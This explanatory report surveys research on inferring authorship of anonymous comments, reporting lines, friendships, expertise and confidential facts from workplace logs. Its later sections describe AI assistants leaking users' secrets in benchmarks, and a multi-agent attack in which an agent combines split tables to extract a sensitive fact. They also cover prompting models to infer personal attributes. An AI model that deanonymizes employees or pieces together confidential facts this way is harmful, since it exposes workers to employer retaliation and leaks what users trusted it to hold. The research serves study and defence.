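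Results vary greatly with the model. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests on Enron emails and blog posts in which models compared a text with samples by each candidate. GPT-4 scored 84% on a measure that combines precision and recall, GPT-3.5 scored 31%, and a Mistral model scored 11%. Habib and colleagues conclude from their own tests on blogs that the open models they tried still can't identify authors reliably. When their most accurate model had only the candidates' labels and no writing samples, it was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with 15. Random guessing would be right 33.3% and 6.7% of the time, so these two results mainly confirm that a model can't recognize a style it hasn't seen.

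*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a method that picked the right author from ten candidates about 85% of the time, using one sample of each person's film reviews or blog posts. Another method identified programmers from their code about two-thirds of the time among hundreds of candidates. Software companies usually record who wrote each piece of code, so they also have samples from known authors, though shared formatting rules may make colleagues' code more alike than strangers' code.

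It can be hard to tell whether a model has recognized a text's style or its subject. If emails signed by an employee named Joan and an anonymous comment both concern payroll, a model may match them for that reason alone. Researchers studying style try to remove this effect, but someone trying to identify an author has no reason to. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web for possible authors and then gives a language model measurements of style to help it compare them. Rewriting Joan's comment could disguise its style, but it would still mention the new payroll system and the new employee she was training.

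### Comments in staff surveys

No published study appears to have tested language models on comments from a real staff survey whose authors were known. The closest evidence comes from the interviews, which contain far more text. Each of Wen and Li's artificial interviews has eight answers averaging about 100 words each, while a survey comment may be a single sentence. The first answer, in which people describe their job, supplied nearly half of the personal details, and most survey comments have no such introduction.

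Demographic details attached to a survey comment could narrow its possible authors to perhaps ten people before an observer reads a word. The observer then only has to pick the author from those ten. A manager who knows them may be able to do this without a language model, but using one would save a great deal of time if there were 1,000 comments.

A model may also name the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes had the right person in their search results but gave another answer, and in 82% of those cases they named a different real or supposed person. A manager who asks a model who wrote a hostile comment could get the name of an employee who didn't write it. If the comment came from an anonymous survey, that employee would have no easy way to prove they weren't the author.

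## Reconstructing reporting lines, working ties and friendships

Mail and badge logs record contact between employees but not their relationships, so an employer has to infer those even when the logs include names. Joan Birtles exchanged 60 messages in a week with E-1093, who is probably her manager, and left the building three times with E-0358, whom her colleague took for a friend.

Management researchers call the mapping of these relationships organizational network analysis. They traditionally used interviews and surveys, which are accurate but take too much work in a very large company. Logs cover nearly everyone and cost little to analyze, but they show only that people were in contact.

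### From messages to ties

The simplest method is to count the messages between two people and call the pair a tie if the count passes a threshold. Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, compared this with two refinements. The first is a reciprocity score, the geometric mean of the number of messages sent in each direction. If Joan sent her manager 24 messages and received 36, their score would be √(24 × 36), or about 29. A newsletter that sent Joan 60 messages and got no reply would score zero. The second is a normalized score, which expresses each of a person's links as a percentage of their strongest one. If Joan's strongest link is the 60 messages with her manager, 15 messages exchanged with E-0912 would score 25%. This helps prevent someone who writes many emails from appearing close to everybody.

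A message to one person is better evidence of a tie than a message to 40, so analysts often count the two separately or ignore mass mailings. They can also give recent messages more weight. Kareem, Asker and Papapetrou (2017), in *Detecting Hierarchical Ties Using Link-Analysis Ranking at Different Levels of Time Granularity*, ranked people's contacts within time windows of different lengths and combined the rankings by a vote. This can keep two weeks of heavy messaging from outweighing a year of steady contact.

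If an employer knows some of the real ties, from a survey for example, it can train a model to weigh these clues. Matthews, DeWan and Rula (2013), in *Methods for Inferring Health-Related Social Networks among Coworkers from Online Communication Patterns*, did this with nine characteristics of each pair's email, including the number of contacts the two people shared and how one-sided their exchange was. Their method, logistic regression, estimates the probability p of a tie as

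p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉))

Each x is one characteristic, and each b is the weight that training gives it. One-sidedness, for example, is the difference between the number of messages one person sends and half the pair's total, divided by that half. It ranges from 0, when both people send the same number, to 1, when only one of them writes. For Joan and her manager it is (30 − 24)/30, or 0.2. An analyst with badge data could add how often two people leave together and at what time.

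The model learns whichever kind of tie it is trained on, but a log of contact between employees reflects some kinds better than others. People who work together usually contact each other often, though two who share an office may hardly email. Authority may show in who calls meetings, and advice-seeking in occasional questions to someone outside the team. Friendship may leave almost no trace in work email, particularly if the friends talk over lunch or on their own phones.

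Friendships also overlap with other social ties. In *Can Smartphone Co-locations Detect Friendship?*, Malik, Doryab and colleagues (2020) asked members of a student fraternity whom they saw often, whom they considered friends and close friends, and whom they asked for personal or professional advice. Lists of friends closely resembled lists of people seen often, while lists of close friends resembled lists of advisers. A model trained on frequent contact might therefore identify many friends but miss close friends and advisers.

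### Email compared with what employees report

Wuchty and Uzzi had six months of email from a professional services firm and its employees' own lists of their social, professional and mentoring contacts. Employees could name up to nine people and had about five contacts on average. The normalized score found 75.3% of the reported ties and wrongly flagged 12.2% of the other pairs. The reciprocity score found 83.6% but wrongly flagged 22.7%. With a much looser threshold from earlier research, it found 97.3% of the ties but wrongly flagged 68.8% of the other pairs.

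The researchers could identify ties nearly as well without the survey. They repeatedly reassigned the emails among pairs at random and looked for pairs who had exchanged many more than chance would produce. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real tie scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking). The normalized score's AUC fell only from 0.891 to 0.838, so an employer could map many ties without surveying anyone.

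Separating friends from other contacts was harder. Friends exchanged fewer emails than professional contacts did, and fewer even than pairs who reported no tie, so an analyst who ranked Joan's contacts by volume could place her friends near the bottom. Friends replied sooner, after 6.8 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for professional contacts and 49.2 for pairs who reported no tie. But when Wuchty and Uzzi redistributed the emails randomly in time, the average for friends was still 6.5 hours, so eagerness to reply may explain less of the difference than it seems to.

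Matthews and colleagues studied personal ties at Healthways, a US healthcare company. A survey asked employees which colleagues they spent free time with, confided in, asked about health or would join for an outside activity. Logistic regression on five months of email captured more of these ties than two simpler methods. A simple count of messages sent to a single recipient best matched the overall shape of the survey network. The best method therefore depends on whether an employer wants to identify particular friendships or well-connected employees.

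The Healthways study also found that people tended to have a body mass index similar to that of their most frequent email partners. A list of ties can therefore hold some information about health even if nobody mentions health in an email, though it is weak evidence about any one person.

### Few ties among many pairs

A classifier with error rates like those at the professional services firm can report more false ties than real ones, because a company contains far more pairs of employees than close ties. A company of 500 employees has 500 × 499 / 2, or 124,750, pairs. Suppose 2,000 of them are close ties, and a classifier finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will report 1,800 real ties and about 6,140 false ones. Its precision, the share of reported ties that are real, is about 23%.

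To reach a precision of 90% with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly report only 200 ties, or about one for every 614 unconnected pairs. An analyst would probably find it easier to narrow the search first. If only 10,000 pairs exchange email, and they include all 2,000 close ties, the same error rates give 1,800 real ties and 400 false ones, a precision of 82%. But close ties are harder to identify among these pairs, since all of them are in contact.

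The error rates at the professional services firm appear to apply to this harder task, because the comparison pairs there had exchanged email but had not named each other. At the normalized score's error rates, the 10,000 pairs would yield about 1,510 real ties and 980 false ones, a precision of 61%. That would be accurate enough to study how departments work together, but about two in five of the pairs identified as ties would be wrong.

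### Working groups at Hewlett-Packard

Some methods look for groups instead of judging each pair separately. In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Tyler, Wilkinson and Huberman analyzed mail sent between November 2002 and February 2003 at their employer, Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories. They used only senders and recipients, and dropped messages to more than ten people, which left 185,773 emails among 485 employees. They linked two people if the pair had exchanged at least 30 messages and each had sent the other at least five. This rule left out 118 employees, some of whom wrote few emails or used another mail system.

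To find the groups, the researchers looked for links that acted as bridges. If two departments are connected only by one pair of people who write to each other, every chain of contacts between the departments passes through that pair. A link's betweenness is the number of shortest chains that use it. The program repeatedly removed the link with the highest betweenness and recalculated the rest, until the network had separated into groups that could not usefully be divided further. The order of removal affected where some people ended up, so the researchers ran the program 50 times and recorded how often each person landed in each group. Someone who belonged to two projects might appear in one group in 29 runs and in another group in the other 21.

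The program found 66 groups. Of these, 49 lay entirely within one lab or organizational unit, and 17 crossed formal boundaries. One of the 17 consisted of people from three labs who were working on a circuit board for a printer. The program also placed interns, who were missing from the organization chart, with the teams they worked in.

Tyler and colleagues then interviewed 16 people from seven of the groups. All 16 recognized their group as real, although the method had used no subject lines or text. Eleven said it was their department, four a project team and one a discussion forum. Six said one person in it didn't belong, and seven said one or two people were missing. The interviewers showed people a finished list and asked whether it made sense, which probably encouraged them to agree, but their detailed corrections suggest they did check the names.

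The same network gave some indication of rank. The researchers drew it with a program that pulls linked people together and pushes everyone else apart. People closest to the center were on average about two levels below the lab director, and those in the next ring about three and a half. Farther out, the pattern weakened, and people at the outer edge ranked slightly higher than those just inside it. An observer could have used the drawing to guess who the senior managers were, but not to rank ordinary staff.

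### Who reports to whom

Much of the research on inferring authority uses email from Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Investigators made the emails public, but nobody officially confirmed the company's hierarchy, according to *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (2019). Researchers therefore test their methods against job titles and reporting lines that other researchers have pieced together.

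Some of these tests recovered a recognizable hierarchy. *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry* (2018) used the number of emails exchanged among 150 people to place them on a map, and their positions roughly followed their rank. Kareem and colleagues report that their time windows identified managers and subordinates better than more traditional methods. But *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) found that only two of the main executives were among the top ten employees on any of its measures of centrality, which rate how well placed someone is in a network. On one measure, most of the top ten were lawyers, who can be central because many executives consult them, even if they manage none of those executives.

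Who employees communicate with may indicate their authority better than how many contacts they have. *Inferring Social Status and Rich Club Effects in Enterprise Communication Networks* examined calls, messages and email at one corporation and found that managers were more densely connected to one another than their subordinates were. An analyst could therefore look for a tightly linked group and treat its members as likely managers.

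The text of a message can show authority more directly. *Power Networks* (2018) trained a neural network to predict which of two Enron employees outranked the other from the emails between them. It used 13,724 pairs whose relationship was known, and hid greetings and signatures to keep the model from learning particular people's roles. Today's language models can read such messages without special training. If Joan wrote "Could you approve my leave?", a model could guess who managed whom from that one email. The studies of ties described here predate these models, so their results show what simpler methods could do.

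In *Organizational Chart Inference*, Zhang, Yu and Lv (2015) tried to recover a whole organization chart from a workplace social network. They used public activity on Yammer by more than 100,000 Microsoft employees in June 2014, and checked the results against the company's actual chart. On Yammer, employees can follow colleagues, join groups, and reply to or like posts.

The method first assigned everyone a level, with the chief executive at level 1. It relied on the fact that people tend to follow upward. The probability of following a higher-level manager averaged 31.9%, compared with 11.2% for following a subordinate. If person u follows person v, and c is a person's level, the method adds a penalty of

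max(c(v) − c(u) + 1, 0)

Suppose Joan is at level 6 and her manager is at level 5. The penalty is zero if Joan follows her manager and two if her manager follows her. The method searched for the set of levels that gave the lowest total penalty. It also required people with more followers to rank at least as high as people with fewer, and it kept the chart from becoming too flat or too deep.

It then scored possible reporting lines between neighboring levels, using seven clues such as shared groups, replies and likes. Finally, it chose the best set of lines in which each employee had exactly one manager and no manager had more than a fixed number of subordinates, such as 15. These limits raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.87, because a strong match between Joan and one manager ruled out all the others.

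The method put 68% of employees at the right level and identified the top two levels perfectly. Of the 100 reporting lines it scored highest, 87 were correct, so an observer could trust its highest-scoring predictions. But 100 lines are a tiny part of a large company's chart, and the AUC doesn't measure how many of the other lines were right. Zhang and colleagues also used the real chart to find the typical depth setting that gave the best accuracy, so an outsider without that chart might do worse.

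A later study of Microsoft's email, *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022), was less encouraging. It used the true reporting lines and the number of emails between every pair of employees in May 2019. About 197,000 employees, in 88 large teams, appeared in both datasets. On average, 9.1% of pairs within a team had exchanged at least one email that month, compared with 0.2% of pairs in different teams. People closer together on the organization chart also emailed each other more. Email therefore reveals a good deal about which part of a company someone works in.

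Reporting lines were much harder to recover. The researchers tested two published methods on the 72 teams with no more than 3,000 members. One assumes that senior people rarely write to junior ones, and the other that contact steadily declines with distance on the chart. As a baseline, the researchers joined everyone in a team through the links with the least email, which is nearly the opposite of how people work with their managers. Neither published method consistently beat this baseline. A simple tree built from the links with the most email did best, and it was more accurate near the top of the hierarchy than lower down.

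Josephs and colleagues argue that the published methods rest on overly simple theories. For example, senior and junior staff at Microsoft wrote to each other more often than they would if contact declined steadily as the gap in rank grew. Yammer may also have made the task easier, because following someone is a one-way choice that often reflects rank, while a working email exchange goes both ways. Neither study used calendars, which would give an analyst further clues, such as Joan's half-hour with her manager every Monday.

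An outsider or a software vendor would gain more from these methods than the employer, which usually has its own organization chart. An outsider may not even need internal data, in which case removing names from internal logs would not prevent these inferences. Fire, Puzis and Elovici (2013), in *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks*, collected public Facebook profiles of people who said they worked for one of six technology companies. At a small hardware company, they found 165 employees and 726 links among them. By grouping the employees according to these links and looking up some of their jobs elsewhere, they could identify a research unit in Asia and a startup the company had acquired. They also report that they could identify people in leadership roles from the links alone.

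### Proximity and friendship

Wi-Fi and Bluetooth data can show who spends time near whom, including people who never email each other. Most of the evidence comes from students. In *Leveraging WiFi Network Logs to Infer Social Interactions*, Das Swain, Kwon and colleagues (2020) used a US university's ordinary Wi-Fi logs, which have irregular gaps. They worked out when each phone was moving between access points and assumed it stayed in one place the rest of the time. For 46 students and 34 lectures, they identified who was in the room together with 89% precision and 75% recall. An employer with similar logs could probably tell who had attended the same long meeting.

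Phone data can show more exactly who was near whom. *Inferring Person-to-person Proximity Using WiFi Signals* (Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues, 2016) compared the lists of access points that pairs of phones could detect at about the same time. The data came from about 800 students in Denmark, whose phones also recorded each other by Bluetooth, so the researchers could check which pairs were within about ten meters. The best model had an AUC of 0.89. An employer's network doesn't normally record every access point a phone can detect, but an app on the phone might.

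People can be near each other without talking. In *Finding Dory in the Crowd*, Katevas, Hänsel and colleagues (2018) combined Bluetooth with motion sensors at a 45-minute social event for 24 people. They detected who was interacting with a precision of 77.8% and a recall of 86.5%, considerably better than proximity alone. They also describe wearable badges that, unlike ordinary door cards, use infrared sensors and microphones to detect face-to-face conversation. Das Swain and colleagues cite research that used such badges to study how interactions relate to workplace performance. Such a badge could show that Joan spoke to someone for 20 minutes, but not whether they were friends or whether she had any choice about the conversation.

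Several studies have tried to identify friends from phone and Wi-Fi data. Sekara and Lehmann (2014), in *The Strength of Friendship Ties in Proximity Sensor Data*, found that among 134 students, pairs whose phones detected each other only weakly were less likely to be friends on Facebook. Primault, Boutet and colleagues (2018), in *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy*, describe a test on a Swiss campus that used Wi-Fi to distinguish friends from classmates and others, with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. In a company where friends are a small share of all pairs, a test with those rates would wrongly label far more pairs as friends than it would correctly identify.

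To examine how much inferences about friendship depend on the model, Malik and colleagues collected about two months of phone location and Wi-Fi data from 48 fraternity members. They calculated 2,513 measures of each pair's movements, such as their average distance apart at night. An earlier study had reported that friends spent visibly more time near each other than other pairs. The fraternity data showed the same pattern when averaged over the whole period, but the pattern didn't help predict who was friends with whom because individual pairs varied too much from week to week.

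They therefore trained a model on all the measurements and tested it in three ways. The baseline is the accuracy of always predicting that two people aren't friends.

| Test | Baseline accuracy | Model accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship reports split at random | 77.4% | 80.1% | 69% | 21% |
| Pairs the model had not seen | 77.4% | 79.2% | 65% | 17% |
| A different four-week period | 77.9% | 79.1% | 68% | 11% |

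The random split is the easiest test, because the training data may include the same pair in another week. Malik and colleagues describe its result as 30% above a random baseline. The 30% is a correlation of 0.30 between the predictions and the truth, while accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. When the model used only the 19 most consistently useful measurements, recall in the test on a different period doubled to 23%, but precision fell to 58%. The model also failed to detect when friendships began or ended.

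About 23% of the pairs in the fraternity were friends, a far higher share than in the company of 500. If the model from the random split had the same error rates in the company, it would find about 420 of the 2,000 close ties and report about 3,390 false ones, so only 11% of the ties it reported would be real.

It might do even worse in an office. Many of the 19 useful measurements concerned where people were at night, when most office badge systems have nothing to record. Employers also assign desks and schedule meetings, so two people may spend all week side by side without liking each other. Choices that work doesn't explain are better evidence of friendship. Joan and E-0358 are in different departments, so their three shared exits at lunchtime suggest friendship more strongly than a year at neighboring desks would. But they may have left at 12:30 because both their lunch breaks start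 then.

### Acting on an inferred tie

The harm a mistake does depends on how the result is used. Healthways' data came from an effort to improve employees' health by finding well-connected people, so a false tie might lead a health program to approach the wrong person. Tyler and colleagues suggested using their method to find leaders in covert networks, and Zhang and colleagues proposed identifying the leaders of terrorist organizations for "precise strikes". A precision of 87% among the 100 most confident links means that 13 of them are false, which would be a poor basis for choosing targets.

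None of these studies follows a leak inquiry or a union drive in which an employer relied on inferred ties, so they can't show how often this has harmed employees. They do show that people can spot mistakes in the inferred groups if allowed to see them. At Hewlett-Packard, researchers showed the 16 people they interviewed a list of the colleagues in their group, and six pointed out someone who didn't belong.

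## Inferring what employees know, think and plan

Joan Birtles's colleague concluded from a calendar and some page visits that she was expecting a child. This was not in the file, and only Joan could have told him whether he was right. Other guesses about private knowledge are easier to check. For example, if he had concluded that she understood maternity pay, he could have asked her to calculate it for a sample case.

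A program might try to infer an employee's expertise, the confidential facts she knows, her traits and states of mind, or her intentions. Some of these inferences are easier to check than others. A practical test can confirm expertise, but an outsider may have to wait for an announcement to learn whether a guess about a confidential fact was right. Researchers measure personality and stress largely by asking people about themselves, and an intention can change before anyone acts on it. A program's success in finding experts therefore doesn't show that it can detect a planned resignation.

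### How software ranks experts

Large organizations have used software to find experts for more than two decades, because employees often don't know which colleague to ask. Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Biased Assessment of Expert Finding Systems*, describe two common methods. A program can combine all of an employee's documents into one profile and compare that with the search. Or it can rank the documents separately and give credit to the people linked to them, which has generally worked better. In the version Decorte and colleagues tested, an employee's score is

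score = Σ 1/rank(d)

where the sum runs over the retrieved documents d linked to her. Suppose somebody searches for "maternity pay". If Joan wrote the documents ranked first and fourth, she scores 1 + 1/4, or 1.25. A colleague who wrote the documents ranked second and third scores 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83, so Joan comes out above him.

This score depends on how well a person's documents match the search. Someone who wrote ten messages asking how maternity pay works could rank above the person who answered all ten in a single message.

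Other methods add network position. Coscia, Rossetti and colleagues (2013), in *You Know Because I Know*, reason that someone who doesn't know a subject may still be a good route to somebody who does. Their method gives each person a starting score for each subject and then passes part of it along their connections. The amount that person u receives from a contact v is

(w × r)^(1/ℓα) / (n_u + n_v)

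Here w is v's score, r is the importance of the type of connection between u and v, and n_u and n_v are their numbers of contacts. ℓ is the number of steps the knowledge has traveled, and α sets how quickly it fades with distance. Suppose α is 1, r is 0.5, and Joan's manager scores 40 on pensions. If Joan has 6 contacts and her manager has 14, the manager adds (40 × 0.5)/(6 + 14), or 1 point, to Joan's pension score.

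Coscia and colleagues applied the method to 5,913 Enron email addresses. They treated the eight most common words in subject lines as topics, and each person's starting score for a topic was the number of times they had used that word. Such a score reflects what people wrote about and whom they could ask. It is useful for deciding where to send a question, but it doesn't show that anyone can answer it.

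Some systems try to find expertise that nobody has documented. Mahmood, Ghani and colleagues (2020), in *EER*, propose using feedback from coworkers to do this. *Personalized Expertise Search at LinkedIn* (2016) describes a system that scored more than 350 million members on about 40,000 skills. It could score members on skills missing from their profiles, based on the skills they listed.

### Testing a guess about expertise

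To test any of these methods, researchers need to know who the experts are. Tilburg University in the Netherlands asked its staff to choose their areas of knowledge from a list of more than 2,000. The 761 employees who did so chose 6.4 areas on average. When 239 of them each reviewed up to 100 suggestions from software, the average rose to 8.6, so people had forgotten or overlooked some of what they knew.

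However, the software that made the suggestions matched literal words, so it missed synonyms. Decorte and colleagues examined 290 niche subjects, such as extreme value theory, that two or three of these employees had listed unprompted. The software had suggested only 43% of these subjects to every employee who had listed them. Anyone who uses the expanded profiles to test another word-matching program will overestimate how well it finds experts, because both programs miss the same ones.

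Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, tested seven language models on 27,188 messages that 43 people wrote in a company's Slack over seven and a half years. The models read the channels each person had joined, listed skills and technical terms, and judged whether the person knew each one, might know it, or had shown too little evidence. The researchers averaged these judgments across channels. Then 27 of the people, 18 employed and nine students, rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100 without seeing the models' estimates.

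The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from people's own ratings by 21.1 points on average, and half its estimates were within 15 points. Two Claude models were off by 27 to 28 points and three GPT models by about 33. Watanabe and Ishimaru do not compare these errors with a simple guess. If the self-ratings had been spread evenly over the scale, a program that answered 50 every time would have been off by about 26 points, and only the two Gemini models would have been more accurate. The real ratings may have been less evenly spread, which would make a constant guess even more accurate.

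The participants had each written between 3 and 10,819 messages. The estimates were poor for people who had written very few, but people who wrote a great deal were no easier to judge than people who wrote a moderate amount. Much workplace chat consists of thanks, jokes and arrangements to meet, and a skilled employee may rarely discuss what she does well.

The test also had the weakness Decorte and colleagues identified at Tilburg, because participants rated only the terms that models had extracted. It measures whether the models judged those skills correctly, but not how many others they missed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, though they would still have only the chat as evidence.

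### Products that infer skills

Microsoft sells this kind of inference as part of its office software. Its People Skills service builds a skill profile for each employee from documents, emails, chats and meetings. Microsoft's *Skill sources and AI transparency* lists the data it may use, including document titles and summaries, email subject lines, Teams meeting transcripts and the job titles of an employee's most frequent contacts. In January 2026 the service became available to holders of the widely used E3 and E5 business licenses, according to Topedia's *AI skill inferencing in People Skills expands to Microsoft 365 E3/E5 users* (2026).

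The service uses language models to match each person's activity to the closest entries in a list of skills. In Microsoft's example, someone who creates a document on front-end development may receive the tags "web development", "React" or "Angular". React and Angular are competing tools for building websites, and a person who knows one may never have used the other. The service normally updates its inferences every 30 days and ignores activity more than 90 days old, so if Joan runs the year-end payroll every spring, that work might not affect her profile in the autumn. Microsoft warns that the service may perform poorly for soft skills and for people who do little of their work in Microsoft software.

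Employees can confirm or reject each skill or turn the inference off. Managers can see individual team members' skills, including inferred ones, while HR analysts see totals. Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills* states that the product is not designed for performance management or decisions about promotion or pay, but that administrators decide how their organization uses the data. Microsoft told customers that employers can export confirmed skills to other systems but, for privacy reasons, cannot export inferred ones. Managers could still consider the inferred skills they have seen when deciding whom to promote.

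Microsoft measures quality by how often users confirm or reject the suggestions, and aims for the system to be "accurate in aggregate". Confirmation rates don't reveal skills the system never suggested, and people may accept flattering suggestions that aren't true. A service that is accurate in aggregate can also be wrong about an individual employee like Joan. *People Skills Rolling Out Within Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a trial in which the service listed Exchange, Microsoft's email server, among the writer's skills but left out SharePoint and Teams, although he had often written about SharePoint too.

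Some vendors publish much higher figures. TechWolf advertises an approach that "exceeds 90% accuracy" in *All content on Skill Inference*, and elsewhere puts its accuracy at about 95%. Such figures mean little without a definition of accuracy. At Tilburg, even the expanded profiles contained fewer than nine of more than 2,000 areas on average, so a program that listed no areas for anyone would be right about over 99% of the employee-area pairs. A vendor could instead define accuracy as the share of suggestions that employees accept, which would be high if the software suggested obvious skills, such as "payroll" for payroll staff.

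The Slack test doesn't disprove TechWolf's figures, since it used different software, less data and a stricter scale. TechWolf argues that employees rate their own skills badly, and if so, some of the models' apparent errors may have been the participants' mistakes. But the test doesn't support an accuracy of 90%, and two of TechWolf's researchers, Decorte and Van Hautte, helped show that having people check a program's suggestions can inflate its score. A buyer should ask who decided which skills the employees had, and whether those people had already seen the software's answers.

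### Deducing a confidential fact

Employees also hold facts that their employer wants to keep secret, and an observer may be able to deduce one from records that are harmless separately. Suppose Joan's company is secretly negotiating a merger with a competitor in Rotterdam. An employee in the facilities team can see three kinds of record:

- The finance director, the chief lawyer and the head of HR have held a private meeting every Thursday since March.
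- Two document titles read "Heron: combined headcount" and "Heron: payroll systems compared".
- The finance director and the head of HR have flown to Rotterdam three times.

No record mentions a merger. But "combined headcount" suggests two workforces, and the flights suggest whose the other one is.

The employee can work out how far the clues should move him. Suppose he would otherwise put the chance of a merger at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. He thinks such meetings are four times as likely in a company planning a merger as in one that isn't, the document titles five times as likely, and the flights three times as likely. If the clues are independent, the new odds are

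(1/49) × 4 × 5 × 3 = 60/49

which is a probability of about 55%. They probably aren't independent, because a large joint contract with the Rotterdam company could explain both the meetings and the flights. If the flights add nothing once he knows about the meetings, the probability falls to 29%. Someone who treats related clues as separate confirmations will be too confident.

An AI could also use these records to infer who knows the secret. The three people in the Thursday meeting almost certainly do. Joan's manager edited the payroll comparison but may not know, since her bosses could have told her it was a routine review. Replacing employees' names with codes would hide some of this, but the phrase "combined headcount" would still hint at the secret, which is about the company rather than any one employee.

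In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this kind of inference with language-model agents. They split invented data among several agents so that no single table contained the sensitive fact. In one example, separate tables linked employee numbers to flights, payment methods, names and approvals. An attacking agent could ask for one table after another and learn that Jane Smith in marketing had flown to Honolulu on a company voucher, and which manager had approved it.

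Some of the 119 scenarios were attempts to learn sensitive facts, and others were harmless tasks that also required combining tables. The attacker was always the model Qwen3-32B, while the researchers varied the model and strategy of the agents holding the data. In the plain version, those agents reasoned step by step about each question. In another, they considered all the attacker's questions so far and tried to infer its goal. In a third, they shared their histories and voted on whether to answer, and a single objection blocked the answer.

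| Model holding the data | Strategy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Plain reasoning | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Considering the asker's aim | 11.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Shared history and vote | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain reasoning | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Considering the asker's aim | 3.4% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shared history and vote | 10.1% | 69.7% |
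| GPT-5 | Plain reasoning | 29.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Considering the asker's aim | 5.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Shared history and vote | 12.0% | 66.3% |

With plain reasoning, attacks on Qwen and Gemini succeeded as often as harmless tasks did. This suggests that many attacks failed for the same ordinary reasons as the harmless tasks, and that neither model was specifically protecting the sensitive facts, although Patil and colleagues count every failed attack as blocked. With GPT-5, by contrast, harmless tasks succeeded more than twice as often as attacks.

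The success rates are roughly an upper limit for this attacker, because the researchers gave it a correct plan for each attack. A real employee would first have to realize that the flights, meetings and document titles were connected. The better defenses also had help, because the researchers told the agents which combinations of facts were sensitive. To protect the merger this way, somebody would have had to list calendars, titles and flights as a dangerous combination in advance, and the list itself would be a clue to the merger.

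In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) rank inference by combination as one of the two least-protected risks. The other is inference across separate sessions, in which someone asks for one piece of information on Monday and another on Thursday. They found only one safeguard that covers both risks, information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it into anything made from that data. A summary that drew on the Heron titles and the travel records would then inherit the restrictions on both.

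An assistant's own searches can also be clues. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project called MosaicLeaks, which studied how an outsider could reconstruct a company's private facts from the queries a research agent sends to outside tools. If the head of HR asked an assistant to look up Dutch redundancy law and then the Rotterdam company's pension scheme, whoever ran the search service could make a good guess at the reason.

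### Passing on a secret

A model that deduces a merger from calendars and flights has inferred something the data didn't state. Many tests of workplace assistants measure only whether a model reveals confidential information it has read, such as by repeating "we sign on Friday" from an email to the wrong person, which requires no inference.

CI-Work, the test by Fu and colleagues, is one of these. In the standard version of its 125 invented tasks, an assistant writing a message for a user can retrieve four facts the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't see. The researchers counted a violation whenever the message disclosed at least one sensitive fact. Across nine models, the violation rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's rate was low partly because its messages were uninformative. They contained only 53% of the facts the recipients needed,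 compared with 95% for Grok-3.

Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates, and leaks to superiors are worse for an employee whose assistant can read her private chats. Users could also cause leaks unintentionally. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when they listed useful sources without first checking them for sensitive material. A general instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered its violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but the share of necessary facts that its messages included also fell, from 93% to 81%.

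An assistant can expose a plan to resign in the same way. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who discusses leaving with a colleague and later asks an assistant to write to her manager about her future goals. The assistant finds the chat and writes that she has accepted a job elsewhere. The researchers also simulated communities in which another model questioned assistants about secrets planted in users' messages. The assistants fully revealed a secret in 15.8% of conversations, or 5.1% when told to protect privacy.

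Some AI replies leave out a sensitive fact but include clues that let the recipient infer it. For example, an assistant asked to decline an invitation for Joan might leave out her pregnancy but mention that she can't fly after June. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five models that had access to sensitive facts about the user while writing routine messages. A recipient could infer those facts an average of 16.8 percentage points more often than the replies stated them. In one test with a privacy instruction, the replies never stated the facts, but the recipient could still infer them 21% to 25% of the time with one guess per reply.

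An access rule could stop an assistant from finding the merger agreement, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from deducing the merger from titles and calendars that everyone is allowed to see. Both CI-Work and the split-table experiment used invented data, so neither measures how often anyone could deduce a real company's secrets from its records.

### Traits and states of mind

Language models can also infer personal attributes from ordinary text. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks beyond memorized training data, Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can derive someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from conversation that contains no direct identifiers.

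*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) sets out the method formally. The observer puts a person's text into a prompt that asks for a set of attributes, such as age, location and gender, and the model returns a guess for each. The observer doesn't need to train the model and can improve the results by rewording the prompt. For N people and k attributes, one can calculate accuracy as

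accuracy = (1/Nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ŷᵢⱼ = yᵢⱼ]

where yᵢⱼ is person i's true value for attribute j, ŷᵢⱼ is the guess, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

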